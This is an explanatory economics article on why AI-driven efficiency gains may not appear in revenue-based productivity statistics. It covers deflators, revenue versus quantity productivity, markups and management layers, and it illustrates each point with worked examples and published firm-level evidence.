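# Where AI productivity gains appear in economic statistics: prices, product quality and organizational capital

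## How productivity statistics are built

Productivity is output divided by the input used to make it, such as tonnes of steel per hour of work or insurance claims processed per clerk. Government agencies publish productivity figures for whole economies and industries, and economists estimate them for single firms. Both now serve as evidence on whether artificial intelligence is making economies more productive.

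Statistical agencies mostly observe what a firm sold, what it charged and whom it paid. None observes how well the firm works, so the evidence on productivity is harder to interpret than it looks. When AI improves a firm's knowledge or organization, customers may get the gain as a lower price or a better product, or the firm may put it into new ways of working that do not appear on its balance sheet. How much of the gain shows up in the published figure depends on the steps used to calculate that figure from sales records. Studies of firms handle those steps differently from the national accounts, the official system of statistics from which agencies calculate GDP.

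Economists had similar trouble with computers. In 1987 Robert Solow, whose growth model still underlies the official productivity figures, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The puzzle took about 13 years to resolve. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) attribute its resolution to the passage of time, better official statistics, new research and a real acceleration in the production and use of information technology.

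### From sales to real output

Suppose a market research firm has 100 workers who each write 100 reports a year, and each report sells for $1,000. Revenue is price times quantity, so the firm takes in 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million a year, or $100,000 per worker.

Suppose revenue climbs to $11 million. The firm may have written 1,000 more reports, which is growth, or charged 10% more for the same 10,000, which is inflation. A statistician with a count of reports could settle the matter at once, but usually there is no count. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, has no estimate of physical quantities for most of the components it adds up, as BEA's *Estimating Methods* explains. So it works back from the money with a deflator, a price index that turns money values into real quantities:

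real output = revenue ÷ (price index ÷ 100)

If the index for reports has risen from 100 to 110, the $11 million converts to $10 million of real output, so real output has not grown. If the index has stayed at 100, real output is up 10%.

With several products, measured growth in quantity also depends on which year's prices are used as weights. In BEA's example, shoppers buy 10 apples at $0.20 and 30 oranges at $0.10 in the first year, then 20 apples at $0.25 and 20 oranges at $0.20 in the second. Spending rises from $5 to $9. The quantity of fruit grows by 20% when valued at first-year prices, but by only 6% at second-year prices. Both figures are valid, so BEA takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives growth of 12.7%. It repeats the calculation for each pair of neighbouring years so that the weights never get far out of date.

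Statisticians must also compare prices for the same product in both years. If this year's report is better than last year's but costs the same, the customer gets more for the money. Quality adjustment records that improvement as a fall in price, so that real output rises. The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a chapter drafted for the 2025 edition of the international accounting standard, uses the word "volume" rather than "quantity" because adding ten cars of one type to twenty of a better type would ignore the difference in quality. Agencies have several adjustment techniques, from following identical items over time to regressing prices on product characteristics, but none works everywhere.

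Some output has no market price. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, the handbook behind the official US productivity figures, the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates the output of government, households and the nonprofit institutions that serve them mainly from what they pay their workers. Measured output therefore moves with labor input, and measured productivity hardly changes however much work the staff get done. A tax authority that used AI to check twice as many returns with the same staff would show almost no productivity gain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes these sectors from its business-sector productivity figures to avoid this bias.

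### Taking away the inputs

Gross output is the total value of what a producer sells. Intermediate inputs are the goods and services it buys from other businesses and uses up in production. For the report firm, these are electricity, data subscriptions and an outside proofreader. Value added is gross output minus intermediate inputs, and the value added of all industries sums to GDP. Without the subtraction, the accounts would count the proofreader's work twice, once in the proofreader's sales and again in the price of the report.

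If the report firm has a gross output of $10 million a year and spends $2 million on intermediate inputs, its value added is $8 million. The international standard recommends calculating real value added by double deflation. This means deflating the firm's output by the price of reports and its intermediate inputs by their own prices, then subtracting the deflated inputs from the deflated output.

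Labour productivity is real output divided by hours worked or by the number of workers. It is simple, and it rises for all sorts of reasons. If the firm buys faster computers, output per worker goes up even though nobody has had a new idea. Total factor productivity, or TFP, tries to correct for that. It is the part of output growth left over after the statistician subtracts the growth of all measured inputs, each weighted by its share of total cost:

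TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × labour growth) − (capital share × capital growth) − (intermediate share × intermediate growth)

When the measure of output is value added, the last term drops out, since the intermediate inputs have already gone.

Suppose wages make up 60% of the report firm's costs, capital 20% and intermediate inputs 20%. The firm hires 10% more workers, changes nothing else, and output rises by 9%. Labour productivity falls by about 1%, as each worker has slightly less equipment to use. But the extra workers account for only 0.6 × 10% = 6 percentage points of the output growth, so TFP rises by the remaining 3%.

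The formula uses cost shares because nobody observes how much output rises when one input rises by 1%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that markets are competitive, so employers pay each input what it adds to output, and that returns to scale are constant, so doubling every input doubles output. Under these assumptions, an input's share of costs equals the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in that input. If firms have a lot of market power, the first assumption fails and the cost shares are somewhat inaccurate.

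In the bureau's accounts, growth in labour productivity is approximately TFP growth, plus capital's share times the growth of capital per hour worked (capital deepening), plus labour's share times the improvement in the mix of workers by education and experience. AI can affect more than one of these terms. When a company buys servers and software, part of its gain in labour productivity is counted as capital deepening, and only the part that the equipment does not account for is counted as TFP growth.

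TFP is a residual, so it includes whatever the statistician failed to measure elsewhere. That covers new technology, better management, economies of scale, changes in how heavily factories are used, and measurement error. Highfill and Samuels point out that businesses may get AI free or bundled with other products, and that if the accounts mismeasure the quantity or quality of an input or output, the error raises or lowers measured TFP growth.

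### The same sum in prices

There is a second way to arrive at TFP, and it uses no quantities. Everything a firm takes in goes to somebody: to its workers, its suppliers or the owners of its capital, if profit counts as capital's pay. So revenue equals total payments to inputs, and the two must grow at the same rate:

output price growth + output quantity growth = input price growth + input quantity growth

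Both terms on the right are averages weighted by cost share. TFP growth is output quantity growth minus input quantity growth. Move the terms around and it is also this:

TFP growth = input price growth − output price growth

Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, use this version to look for effects of AI in American industries. Their reasoning is that if a producer can charge less while its inputs cost the same, its production process must have improved. The same reasoning applies when input prices rise. If the report firm's wages rise by 5%, its other input prices don't change and it still charges $1,000, then its TFP has grown by 0.6 × 5% = 3%.

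For detailed manufacturing industries, the Bureau of Labor Statistics sets the cost of capital equal to what remains of the value of output after wages and intermediate inputs. A higher profit margin is therefore recorded as a higher price of capital, and the identity still balances. An analyst who looked only at wages, suppliers' prices and the selling price would miss this increase. When a firm becomes more efficient, its TFP growth is the same whether it keeps the gains as profit or passes them on to customers through lower prices, but only the gains it passes on appear in the output price.

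### Whose price index?

Everything so far assumes that the deflator matches what it deflates, which is more or less true in the national accounts. BEA splits GDP into detailed components and divides each by a price index whose definition and coverage closely match it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics usually deflates an industry's output product line by product line. If the price of reports falls and the index for reports records the fall, the same revenue counts as more real output.

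Haltiwanger (2016) explains in *Firm Dynamics and Productivity* that most databases of firms record revenue but not prices, so researchers divide each firm's revenue by a price index for its whole industry. *Unveiling productivity and markup bias* (2025) still lists this practice as a significant obstacle to seeing productivity gains inside firms. An industry index removes the average change in prices but not the difference between one firm's price and everyone else's. A firm that undercuts its rivals therefore appears to have produced less than it did.

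Economists therefore distinguish quantity productivity (TFPQ), the physical units of output per unit of combined inputs, from revenue productivity (TFPR), the sales revenue per unit of combined inputs. TFPR equals TFPQ times the firm's price, although Haltiwanger notes that this strictly requires constant returns to scale. The distinction matters because prices differ between firms in the same industry, even among sellers of near-identical commodities.

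Measuring productivity by revenue instead of physical output understates the productivity of the producers with the best technique, because they tend to charge less. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately. They found that higher physical productivity went with lower prices, and higher revenue productivity with higher prices. Because the error is systematic, a larger sample would not remove it.

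### One firm, four outcomes

An AI tool now lets each worker at the report firm write 125 reports a year, up from a maximum of 100, a gain of 25%. For simplicity, the example assumes that the tool is free, the firm's other inputs stay the same, and its rivals don't change their prices. The industry-wide price index therefore stays at 100, since one firm among very many barely moves it. The last column deflates the firm's output by a price index for its own product.

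| Case | Reports written | Price | Revenue per worker | Output per worker in a firm study | Output per worker with a matching product index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 | – | – |
| A. The price holds | 12,500 | $1,000 | $125,000 | +25% | +25% |
| B. The price falls 20% | 12,500 | $800 | $100,000 | no change | +25%, if the index records the cut |
| C. The reports get better | 10,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 | no change | no change, unless the index credits quality |
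| D. 20 workers redesign the work | 10,000, from 80 workers | $1,000 | $100,000 | no change | no change, and no asset on the books |

Case A is what most people have in mind when they talk about AI and productivity. The firm sells 12,500 reports at the old price, and revenue rises to $12.5 million. The gain appears under every method, but its measured size can differ. Gross output rises by 25%, while value added rises by 31%, from $8 million to $10.5 million. Both figures are correct, but it is easy to mistakenly compare one study's gross-output result with another's value-added result.

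In case B the firm has become just as efficient, but its customers get the whole benefit. It sells 12,500 reports at $800 each, so its revenue is still $10 million. A firm study that divides this revenue by a price index of 100 shows no productivity gain, because the 25% rise in quantity productivity and the 20% fall in price cancel exactly (1.25 × 0.80 = 1). An index that followed this firm's price would stand at 80, giving real output of $10 million ÷ 0.80 = $12.5 million. The price version of TFP also shows the gain, because the output price has fallen while input prices have not changed.

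If all but one of the firm's rivals also adopt the tool and cut their prices, the industry price index falls to about 80, and a firm study measures the adopters' growth correctly. But if the one firm without AI still sells 10,000 reports at $1,000, the study also divides its $10 million in revenue by 0.80. It then credits that firm with 25% growth, the same as the adopters, even though its output has not changed. Because firm studies usually compare firms that use AI with firms that do not, researchers need each firm's own price rather than a better industry-wide index.

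The workers in case C use the time they save to check sources and improve the analysis. They still write 10,000 reports, and the firm still charges $1,000 for each, so neither revenue nor the number of reports changes. If the price agency judged the new report to be worth 25% more than the old one, it would record the unchanged price as a 20% fall, and real output would rise to the equivalent of 12,500 old reports. Without that judgment, measured real output would stay the same. If the firm had raised its price to $1,250 to match the quality, a firm study would have found the full 25% gain. A national price index with no quality adjustment would have counted the increase as inflation, and deflating revenue by that index would have removed the gain. Firm data can therefore show a gain that the national accounts miss, the reverse of case B.

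In Case D, 20 workers write no reports and spend the year working out who should do what now that the tool exists. The other 80 write 125 each, for a total of 10,000. Revenue, payroll and headcount are unchanged, so measured productivity is flat. But the firm has given up 2,500 reports it could have written, worth $2.5 million at the going price, in exchange for a better way of working that should last for years. Economists call this kind of asset organizational capital.

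National accountants would treat a new building differently. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a company that spends $100 million on a factory with one that spends $100 million on developing its own AI model, redesigning its processes and retraining its staff. The factory counts as investment in the nation's capital stock, while much of the AI company's spending counts as an operating cost. Some intangible assets do count as investment. BEA has counted software since 1999, including software that a firm writes for its own use. If the 20 workers had spent their year writing code, the accounts would have credited the firm with extra output and a new asset. Because they spent it rearranging the work, the accounts record their salaries but no output from what they did.

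## Why a more efficient firm may show no gain in revenue productivity

In case B, the report firm's workers became 25% more productive and the firm cut its price by 20%, so its revenue productivity did not change. Under standard textbook assumptions, that price maximizes the firm's profit, although it may look chosen to make the two changes cancel.

### The most profitable price

Suppose the number of reports that customers buy is

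Q = D·P^(−σ)

where P is the price and D stands for how popular the firm's reports are. The exponent σ is the elasticity of demand: a price cut of 1% raises sales by about σ%. It is the same at every price, and it is greater than 1.

On the cost side, let A be the firm's quantity productivity and c the price of one unit of combined inputs. With constant returns to scale, each report costs c/A to make however many the firm writes, so c/A is also the marginal cost. Profit is (P − c/A)·Q. If the firm charges a little more, it earns more on each report and loses some customers. The two effects balance when

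P = σ/(σ−1) · c/A

The factor σ/(σ−1) is the markup, the price divided by marginal cost. Revenue productivity is the price times quantity productivity, so

TFPR = P·A = σ/(σ−1) · c

and A has dropped out. A firm twice as efficient as its rival charges half as much and earns the same revenue per unit of input. D has dropped out too, so popularity makes no difference either.

With σ = 4, the markup is 4/3. Suppose each worker, together with everything that worker uses, costs $75,000 a year. At 100 reports per worker a year, a report costs $750 to make and the firm charges $1,000. The AI tool raises output to 125 reports per worker, which lowers the cost to $600 and the most profitable price to $800. Customers then buy 0.80^(−4) = 2.44 times as many reports, about 24,400. Revenue rises by a factor of 0.80 × 2.44 = 1.95, to $19.5 million. The firm now needs 24,400 ÷ 125 = 195 workers, also 1.95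 times as many as before, so revenue per worker is still $100,000.

The efficiency gain has nearly doubled the firm's sales, headcount and profit. An analyst without price data would see this growth but could not tell what caused it, because a rise in demand could have produced identical records. If the firm had improved nothing and demand for its reports had risen by 95%, it would have kept its price at $1,000, and its revenue and headcount would also have grown to 1.95 times their earlier levels.

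### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

Deflating revenue by an industry-wide price index can make firms without AI look more productive when only their rivals have improved, as happened with the one holdout in the earlier example. Suppose all firms in the report industry start out alike, half of them adopt the tool, and the price index gives each half a fixed and equal weight. The index falls to 0.80^½ × 1^½ = 0.894. Non-adopters lose customers and cut workers in proportion, so their revenue per worker doesn't change.

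| | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per worker | +25% | no change |
| Price | −20% | no change |
| Revenue per worker | no change | no change |
| Revenue per worker ÷ industry index | +11.8% | +11.8% |

The 11.8% figure is correct for the industry as a whole, because it is the geometric average of a 25% gain and no gain. But the calculation assigns 11.8% to both adopters and non-adopters, so the measured effect of adopting AI is zero. A price index with more up-to-date weights would fall further and raise both groups' measured gains, but the difference would still be zero. A regression that compares firms within the same industry and year would also find no effect, because it removes whatever the two groups have in common, which here is the entire measured gain.

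The adopters' sales are now 1.95 times the non-adopters' sales. If customers spend the same total on reports as before, the adopters' share of that spending has risen from half to about two-thirds.

### Output price bias in real data

Economists call this error output price bias, and they worried about it long before AI. *The Inconsistency of Common Scales Estimators when Output Prices are Unobserved* (Klette and Griliches, 1994) shows how it biases estimates of returns to scale. When a firm grows by undercutting its rivals, its revenue grows more slowly than its output. With σ = 4, 10% more reports bring in only about 7.5% more revenue. A researcher who measures output by deflated revenue will then conclude that a firm with constant returns to scale has decreasing returns.

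Klette and Griliches had annual records of Norwegian plants that made metal products and machinery between 1983 and 1989, but no prices for individual plants. In one group of industries, the usual regression implied that 1% more labor, materials and energy produced only 0.91% more output. They then added the growth of the whole industry's sales to the regression to estimate the demand elasticity. A plant can grow with its market without undercutting its rivals, but it usually has to charge less than they do to take their customers. The difference in how revenue responds in the two cases gives the elasticity, which was about 6.2 for this group. The correction raised estimated returns to scale from 0.91 to 1.10, or from decreasing to mildly increasing returns. Results for the other groups were similar, with demand elasticities of up to 12.

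*Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* uses separate data on prices and quantities from five rounds of the US Census of Manufactures, from 1977 to 1997. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson picked eleven products simple enough to count, such as ready-mixed concrete, white bread, block ice and gasoline, and found that young plants charge lower prices than established ones. Revenue figures therefore understate how efficient new plants are and how much they contribute to an industry's productivity growth. Comparing young AI firms with old incumbents by revenue could understate the young firms' efficiency in the same way.

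### Efficiency or distortion?

In 2009, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow built an influential method on the constant-TFPR result. Under that result, differences in efficiency do not make revenue productivity differ between firms, so they attributed the differences to distortions, such as taxes and subsidies, that leave some firms too small and others too big. Suppose one firm pays a 20% tax on its sales and its rivals pay none. It keeps only 80 cents of each dollar, so it charges 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25 times what it otherwise would, and its TFPR is 25% higher than its rivals'. The higher price also reduces its sales and leaves it too small, so moving workers to it from other firms would raise the value of total output.

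Hsieh and Klenow estimated that reaching American levels of efficiency in this sense would raise TFP by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India. Rotemberg and White (2017), who quote those figures, warn that errors in firms' reports can look just like distortions. Bils, Klenow and Ruane later presented misallocation as only one interpretation of the gaps in revenue per input.

Suppose a study finds that firms using AI have 10% higher revenue productivity (TFPR) than similar firms. On Hsieh and Klenow's reading, the gap means that something is stopping the AI users from growing as much as they should. It would be natural to credit the gap to greater efficiency, but on their account efficiency would have left TFPR unchanged.

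The result also depends on which revenue measure the study uses. Blackwood, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity*, distinguish TFPR from the residual of a revenue function, which is the revenue left unexplained after a regression accounts for how revenue (rather than output) responds to inputs. The residual measures how much more a firm could earn from the same inputs. With the AI tool, the report firm's original 100 workers could write 12,500 reports and sell them all at about $946 each, raising revenue by 18%. The residual therefore rises by 18%, while TFPR does not rise once the firm has finished hiring.

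Recovering that 18% from real data requires estimating the revenue function correctly, and Klette and Griliches show how the estimate can fail. If every firm has the same markup and pays the same input prices, revenue is a fixed multiple of cost. A regression of revenue on inputs then gives a slope of one regardless of the technology, and the residual shows no gain. Yet Blackwood and colleagues found that TFPR and the revenue-function residual are highly correlated across American manufacturing plants and vary by similar amounts. In a textbook industry without distortions, only the residual would vary. So either distortions fall mainly on the strongest plants, or the textbook assumptions are wrong.

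### How much of a gain reaches the price

Haltiwanger, Kulick and Syverson (2018), in *Misallocation Measures*, argue that the assumptions are wrong. For TFPR to stay constant, a firm that becomes 1% more efficient must cut its price by 1%. It will do so only if its demand curve has the same elasticity at every price, so that the markup never changes, and its marginal cost doesn't depend on how much it makes. The only exceptions are cases where departures from these two conditions happen to offset each other.

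They tested this on the eleven products from the Census of Manufactures by comparing the prices of more and less efficient plants in the same year. On average, a plant that was 1% more efficient charged only 0.45% less. For each product, they could statistically reject a price reduction of a full 1%.

Errors in reported quantities could distort this test. The researchers calculated each price by dividing a plant's revenue by its quantity, so a plant that overstated its quantity would appear to have lower prices and higher efficiency than it did. But that error pushes the estimated price response towards the textbook value of 1%. The response was still well below 1% when they used each plant's productivity in the previous census to predict its current productivity, which should remove much of the error.

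A defender of the textbook model could also argue that regulators burden large and efficient plants more heavily. Those plants would then charge more than they otherwise would, and prices would respond weakly to efficiency even if the demand curve had the textbook shape. Haltiwanger and colleagues accept that their regression tests the shape of demand and the pattern of distortions together, but they object that assuming whatever pattern of distortions is needed could explain almost any data. They also found that plants with high TFPR were less likely to close, which would be odd if high TFPR mainly showed that a plant was being held back.

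Concrete and ice production in the 1980s differs greatly from market research, and Haltiwanger and colleagues say that their sample does not represent all production. But they cite a large literature on pass-through, the share of a cost change that a firm passes on to its customers in its price. Studies of many kinds of markets find that firms pass on less than the full change.

The table applies several pricing rules to the report firm, whose cost per report has fallen by $150, from $750 to $600.

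| Pricing | New price | Markup | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant elasticity of 4 | $800 | 1.33 | no change |
| Price falls by the full $150 | $850 | 1.42 | +6% |
| Average response in the US plant data | $904 | 1.51 | +13% |
| Straight-line demand curve | $925 | 1.54 | +16% |
| Price stays the same | $1,000 | 1.67 | +25% |

With a straight-line demand curve, customers become less sensitive to price as the price falls, so each further cut raises the quantity sold by a smaller percentage. The firm passes on half the saving, $75, and keeps the other half as a wider margin. The elasticity at the starting price of $1,000 is also 4 here, so the change in the curve's shape alone raises the measured gain from zero to 16%.

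In the second row, the firm passes its entire $150 saving on to customers, yet its revenue productivity still rises by 6%. Pass-through is complete in dollars but incomplete in percentages, because $150 is 20% of the old cost and only 15% of the old price. TFPR stays constant only when pass-through is complete in percentages, which for this firm means cutting the price by $200. A study that finds complete pass-through in dollars therefore doesn't show that TFPR is constant. Haltiwanger and colleagues make this point about a well-known study by Fabra and Reguant, which found almost complete pass-through measured in levels.

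### Hiring, overheads and rising costs

Some of the gain can appear in revenue productivity even if the long-run markup stays the same, partly because hiring takes time. In the months before the report firm hires anyone new, it has 100 workers, 12,500 reports to sell and 18% more revenue per worker. As it grows towards 195 workers and the price falls to $800, the 18% gain gradually disappears. Studies of adopters after six months and after five years could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same successful tool.

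Marginal cost may also rise with output. If the firm has to pay overtime or hire slower writers to produce 24,400 reports, its marginal cost and price both fall by less than 20%, and revenue productivity shows part of the gain. If marginal cost instead falls as the firm grows, the price falls by more than 20% and measured revenue productivity can decline.

Overheads can also affect revenue per worker. Suppose the firm employs another 20 people in accounts and sales, and needs no more of them as it grows. Before AI it earned $10 million with 120 staff, or about $83,300 each. Afterwards it earns $19.5 million with about 215 staff, or $90,700 each, a rise of 9%. The firm would have got the same 9% from nearly doubling in size for any other reason, though the rise could be mistaken for a modest success for the AI tool.

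In lecture slides on misallocation, Klenow (2022) lists overhead costs among the easy extensions of the simple model, and adjustment costs and demand curves with a varying elasticity among the "harder (but still doable)" ones. These extensions make the model more realistic, but they require a researcher to know more about each firm's costs and customers before interpreting its TFPR.

### Why revenue data cannot reveal the markup

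With constant returns to scale and no overheads, TFPR is the markup times the input price c. The last two columns of the pricing table therefore rise together, by 6% from 1.33 to 1.42 and by 25% from 1.33 to 1.67. Revenue productivity reflects only the part of the gain that the firm keeps as margin. It would also rise at a firm that became no more efficient but raised its prices when a competitor closed.

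An obvious next step is to estimate each firm's markup and take it out. One popular method needs no information on demand. If a firm minimizes its costs, then

markup = output elasticity ÷ cost share

where the output elasticity is the percentage rise in output from 1% more of an input that the firm can adjust freely, and the cost share is spending on that input divided by revenue. Before AI, 1% more workers gave the report firm 1% more reports, and its workers cost $7.5 million out of $10 million of revenue. The markup is 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33, which is correct.

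Now suppose the researcher sees revenue but not the number of reports. One percent more workers still write 1% more reports, but to sell them the firm must cut its price by about 0.25%, so revenue rises by only 0.75%. The formula gives 0.75 ÷ 0.75 = 1, as if the firm had no markup. *Some unpleasant markup arithmetic* (Bond, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the formula gives 1 for every profit-maximizing firm. Such a firm keeps adding an input until the last dollar it spends on it brings in one more dollar of revenue. At that point the revenue elasticity equals the cost share, so their ratio is 1 whether the firm is a near-monopolist or a wheat farmer.

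Bond and colleagues also show that, when markups differ between firms, a researcher without data on quantities cannot consistently estimate the output elasticity that the formula requires. Even with that data, they say, the elasticity is hard to estimate when firms have market power. They doubt that anyone can learn much about how markups change over time or differ between firms by applying the formula to revenue data.

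A 10% rise in TFPR at firms that adopt AI can have different explanations. The firms may have become 10% more efficient and kept their prices the same, become 25% more efficient and cut their prices by 12%, or raised their prices by 10% with no gain in efficiency.

### Prices, demand curves and physical output

The most direct remedy is to deflate each firm's revenue by an index of its own price, as in case B, which recovers the full 25% gain. Klette and Griliches cite an early example by Abbott (1991), who found that individual deflators gave different and more plausible productivity estimates for the American hydraulic cement industry than an industry-wide deflator did.

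Without firm-level prices, a researcher can try to infer quantity from revenue. If σ is 4, raising revenue to the power 4/3 recovers the quantity, so 1.95^(4/3) = 2.44, and dividing by 1.95 times the workers gives the correct 25%. Hsieh and Klenow used this method to infer quantity productivity. But it also gives 25% for the firm whose reports only became more popular. When Haltiwanger and colleagues compared these inferred figures with productivity calculated from physical output, the correlation was 0.09. Two of the products, gasoline and carbon black, had estimated demand elasticities so close to 1 that small differences in revenue implied enormous differences in quantity. Dropping them raised the correlation only to 0.29, so the inferred figures were still a poor substitute.

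Estimating demand properly takes more information. In *Discussion of "Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic"*, Ackerberg (2020) describes the usual procedure, in which the economist estimates how customers respond to prices, makes an assumption about how the firms compete, and calculates the marginal cost at which the observed price would maximize profit. If the report firm faces an elasticity of 4 and sets its price independently, a price of $800 implies a marginal cost of $600. If it is secretly colluding with its rivals, the same price implies a lower marginal cost, so a wrong assumption about competition produces a wrong cost estimate.

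Counting physical output avoids all this if the units are comparable. A ton of raw sugar is much the same from any plant, but market research reports vary so much between firms that one may take a day and another a month. Comparing a firm with itself over time makes units more comparable, though its product may still change. Caliendo, Mion and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity and Organization in Portuguese Firms*, had data on both quantities and revenues for manufacturers, and found that adding a layer of management raised quantity productivity by about 6% while revenue productivity fell by about 3%.

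## How knowledge and management structure change costs and prices

Managers at the report firm don't write reports, so hiring one adds to the payroll without directly adding to output. In Portugal, an extra layer of management nevertheless raised quantity productivity while lowering revenue productivity. Economists explain this with a theory about who in a firm needs to know what.

### Passing problems up

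Garicano (2000) set out the theory in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*. Workers face some problems far more often than others, and matching each problem with someone who can solve it is costly. Workers therefore learn to handle the common problems and pass the exceptions to specialists. A writer at the report firm, for instance, can deal with a missing figure but may have to ask a manager what to do when two good sources disagree. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, extended the theory to workers of differing skill. Caliendo and Rossi-Hansberg (2012) extended it to firms that differ in efficiency and in the demand for their products.

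In the 2012 version, each worker meets one problem per unit of time, and the firm gets one unit of output if somebody solves it. F(Z) is the share of problems that people with combined knowledge Z can solve. A manager spends h units of time on every problem that comes up from below. The number of managers the firm needs in layer l is then

n_l = h · n_0 · [1 − F(Z_(l−1))]

where n_0 is the number of workers and Z_(l−1) is the combined knowledge of everyone below layer l. The bracket is the share of problems that nobody lower down can solve. The top layer always consists of one person.

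Suppose the report firm's 100 writers can solve 80% of their problems, and h, the share of a manager's time needed to help with one problem, is 0.05. The firm needs 0.05 × 100 × 0.20 = 1 manager. If it grows to 200 writers and keeps one manager, the writers must solve 90% of their problems themselves, since 0.05 × 200 × 0.10 = 1. The firm must then pay all 200 writers for extra knowledge that each uses on one problem in ten. At $3,000 a year per writer, that costs $600,000 a year.

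Alternatively, the firm can leave the writers as they are and hire two middle managers (0.05 × 200 × 0.20 = 2), who solve half the problems that reach them. The top manager still sees only the remaining 10%. If the middle managers earn $120,000 each, the new layer costs $240,000 and saves the firm $360,000.

For a given number of layers, the average cost curve is U-shaped. A small firm spreads a top manager's full salary over little output. A large firm has to pay many workers for knowledge they rarely use, because otherwise they would ask more questions than the managers have time to answer. Each additional layer moves the bottom of the U to a larger output and a lower cost, and the firm chooses the cheapest structure for its size. If the firm could hire several people for the top layer, it could copy its best structure as it grew, and the right-hand side of each U would be flat. Average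 cost would still fall after the firm added a layer.

### Why revenue productivity can fall

If input prices don't change, revenue productivity is revenue divided by cost. Since price equals the markup times marginal cost,

TFPR = markup × marginal cost ÷ average cost

With constant returns to scale, marginal cost equals average cost and the two cancel out, which is why efficiency had no effect on revenue productivity in the textbook case. They don't cancel for a firm that has just added a layer of management, because it is still small for its new structure and one more report costs less than the average report.

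Suppose the report firm makes 10,000 reports at an average and marginal cost of $750 each, and demand has grown until adding a management layer would leave its profit unchanged. The new layer lowers marginal cost to $675. With a demand elasticity of 4, the firm cuts its price to $900.

| | Old structure | With a new layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1,000 | $900 | −10% |
| Reports sold | 10,000 | 15,242 | +52% |
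| Revenue | $10.0 million | $13.7 million | +37% |
| Cost | $7.5 million | $11.2 million | +50% |
| Average cost | $750 | $736 | −1.9% |
| Quantity productivity | – | – | +1.9% |
| Revenue per dollar of cost | 1.33 | 1.22 | −8.3% |

The fall in revenue productivity doesn't depend on the particular numbers. At the switching point both structures earn the same profit, so revenue and cost must rise by the same amount, here $3.7 million. Revenue was larger than cost before the switch, so it rises by a smaller percentage than cost does.

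If demand keeps growing after the firm reorganizes, average cost falls until it meets marginal cost, and revenue per dollar of cost returns to 1.33. Caliendo, Mion and colleagues describe this pattern in *How important are organizational decisions in determining a firm's productivity?* Revenue productivity rises while a firm grows without reorganizing and drops when it adds a layer. The drop applies to a firm that has only just reached the switching point. A firm whose demand suddenly doubled might make full use of its new structure at once and show no drop.

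### The Portuguese evidence

Caliendo and colleagues tested the theory on Portuguese manufacturers between 1995 and 2005. Every Portuguese firm with at least one employee must report each worker's pay, hours and occupation once a year. The economists linked these records to balance sheets and to survey data on the quantity and value of each product sold by firms with at least 20 employees.

Portuguese law also requires firms to assign each worker to a category according to tasks and skill. The economists grouped the categories into four levels: ordinary employees, higher-skilled professionals, supervisors and middle managers, and top executives. They defined a firm's layers of management as its number of levels minus one, so a firm with only ordinary employees and middle managers has one layer. In a given year, about 12% of firms added a layer and about as many dropped one.

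Wages changed largely as the theory predicts. Firms that grew without adding a layer of management raised pay at every level, which is consistent with needing more knowledgeable staff who ask managers fewer questions. Firms that added a layer hired more people at the existing levels but lowered average pay there.

The economists estimated quantity productivity by subtracting the contributions of the wage bill, materials and capital from each firm's physical output. They did not count management layers as an input because the wage bill already includes managers' pay. Their method allows efficiency, demand and markups to differ between firms and to move together. They calculated markups from output elasticities and cost shares, as in the formula that Bond and colleagues criticized, but they had the quantity data it needs.

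A firm may hire managers because it has had a good year, in which case efficiency would have caused the reorganization rather than resulted from it. To address this, the economists used only the part of each change in layers that they could predict from earlier conditions, such as the firm's past demand, markup, sales and number of layers. The table gives the estimated effect of adding one layer; the signs reverse for a firm that dropped one.

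| Sample | Quantity productivity | Revenue productivity | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that added a layer | +3.7% | −1.8% | −5.9% |
| Firms that dropped a layer | +5.2% | −3.5% | −7.4% |
| All firms, including those that did not reorganize | +6.2% | −2.5% | −7.4% |

Caliendo and colleagues' headline figures, about 6% and 3%, come from the last row. An earlier version of the study gave 8% and 7%. The signs are the same in every row, but the size of the quantity gain is less certain. It was only 2.5% without the correction for reverse causation. That correction relies on past conditions, and a standard test of whether they are safe to use for this purpose gave a borderline result for the full sample.

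In 16 of 19 industries, value added per worker, a common productivity measure in firm studies, tended to fall at firms that added layers of management and rise at firms that dropped them. A researcher with only revenue data would therefore have concluded that adding managers made these firms less productive. Among firms that did not reorganize, however, value added per worker rose with sales in every industry.

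The price cuts were also unusually large. Firms that reorganized changed their prices by 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as their costs. Across all efficiency changes in the same data, this ratio was 0.64 for single-product firms and 0.81 for multi-product firms, and in the American plant data it was 0.45. Caliendo and colleagues explain that a small rise in demand can push a firm past its switching point. The firm then expands a great deal and cuts its price to sell the extra output.

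### Pullovers, fabrics and Chinese competition

Changes at one maker of aluminium cookware closely matched the theory. Between 1996 and 1998, it increased its workforce by 27% and added a second layer of management. Its quantity productivity rose by 16.9%, while its revenue productivity fell by 10%.

A maker of knitted pullovers, by contrast, shrank from 37 employees to 10 and from three layers of management to two after China joined the World Trade Organization and Europe removed its quotas on Chinese clothing. It dismissed its three managers, its pattern-makers and its designer, and concentrated on sewing and embroidery. It sold half as many items at prices 35% higher. Caliendo and colleagues report that its quantity productivity fell by 53% and its revenue productivity rose by 10.3%.

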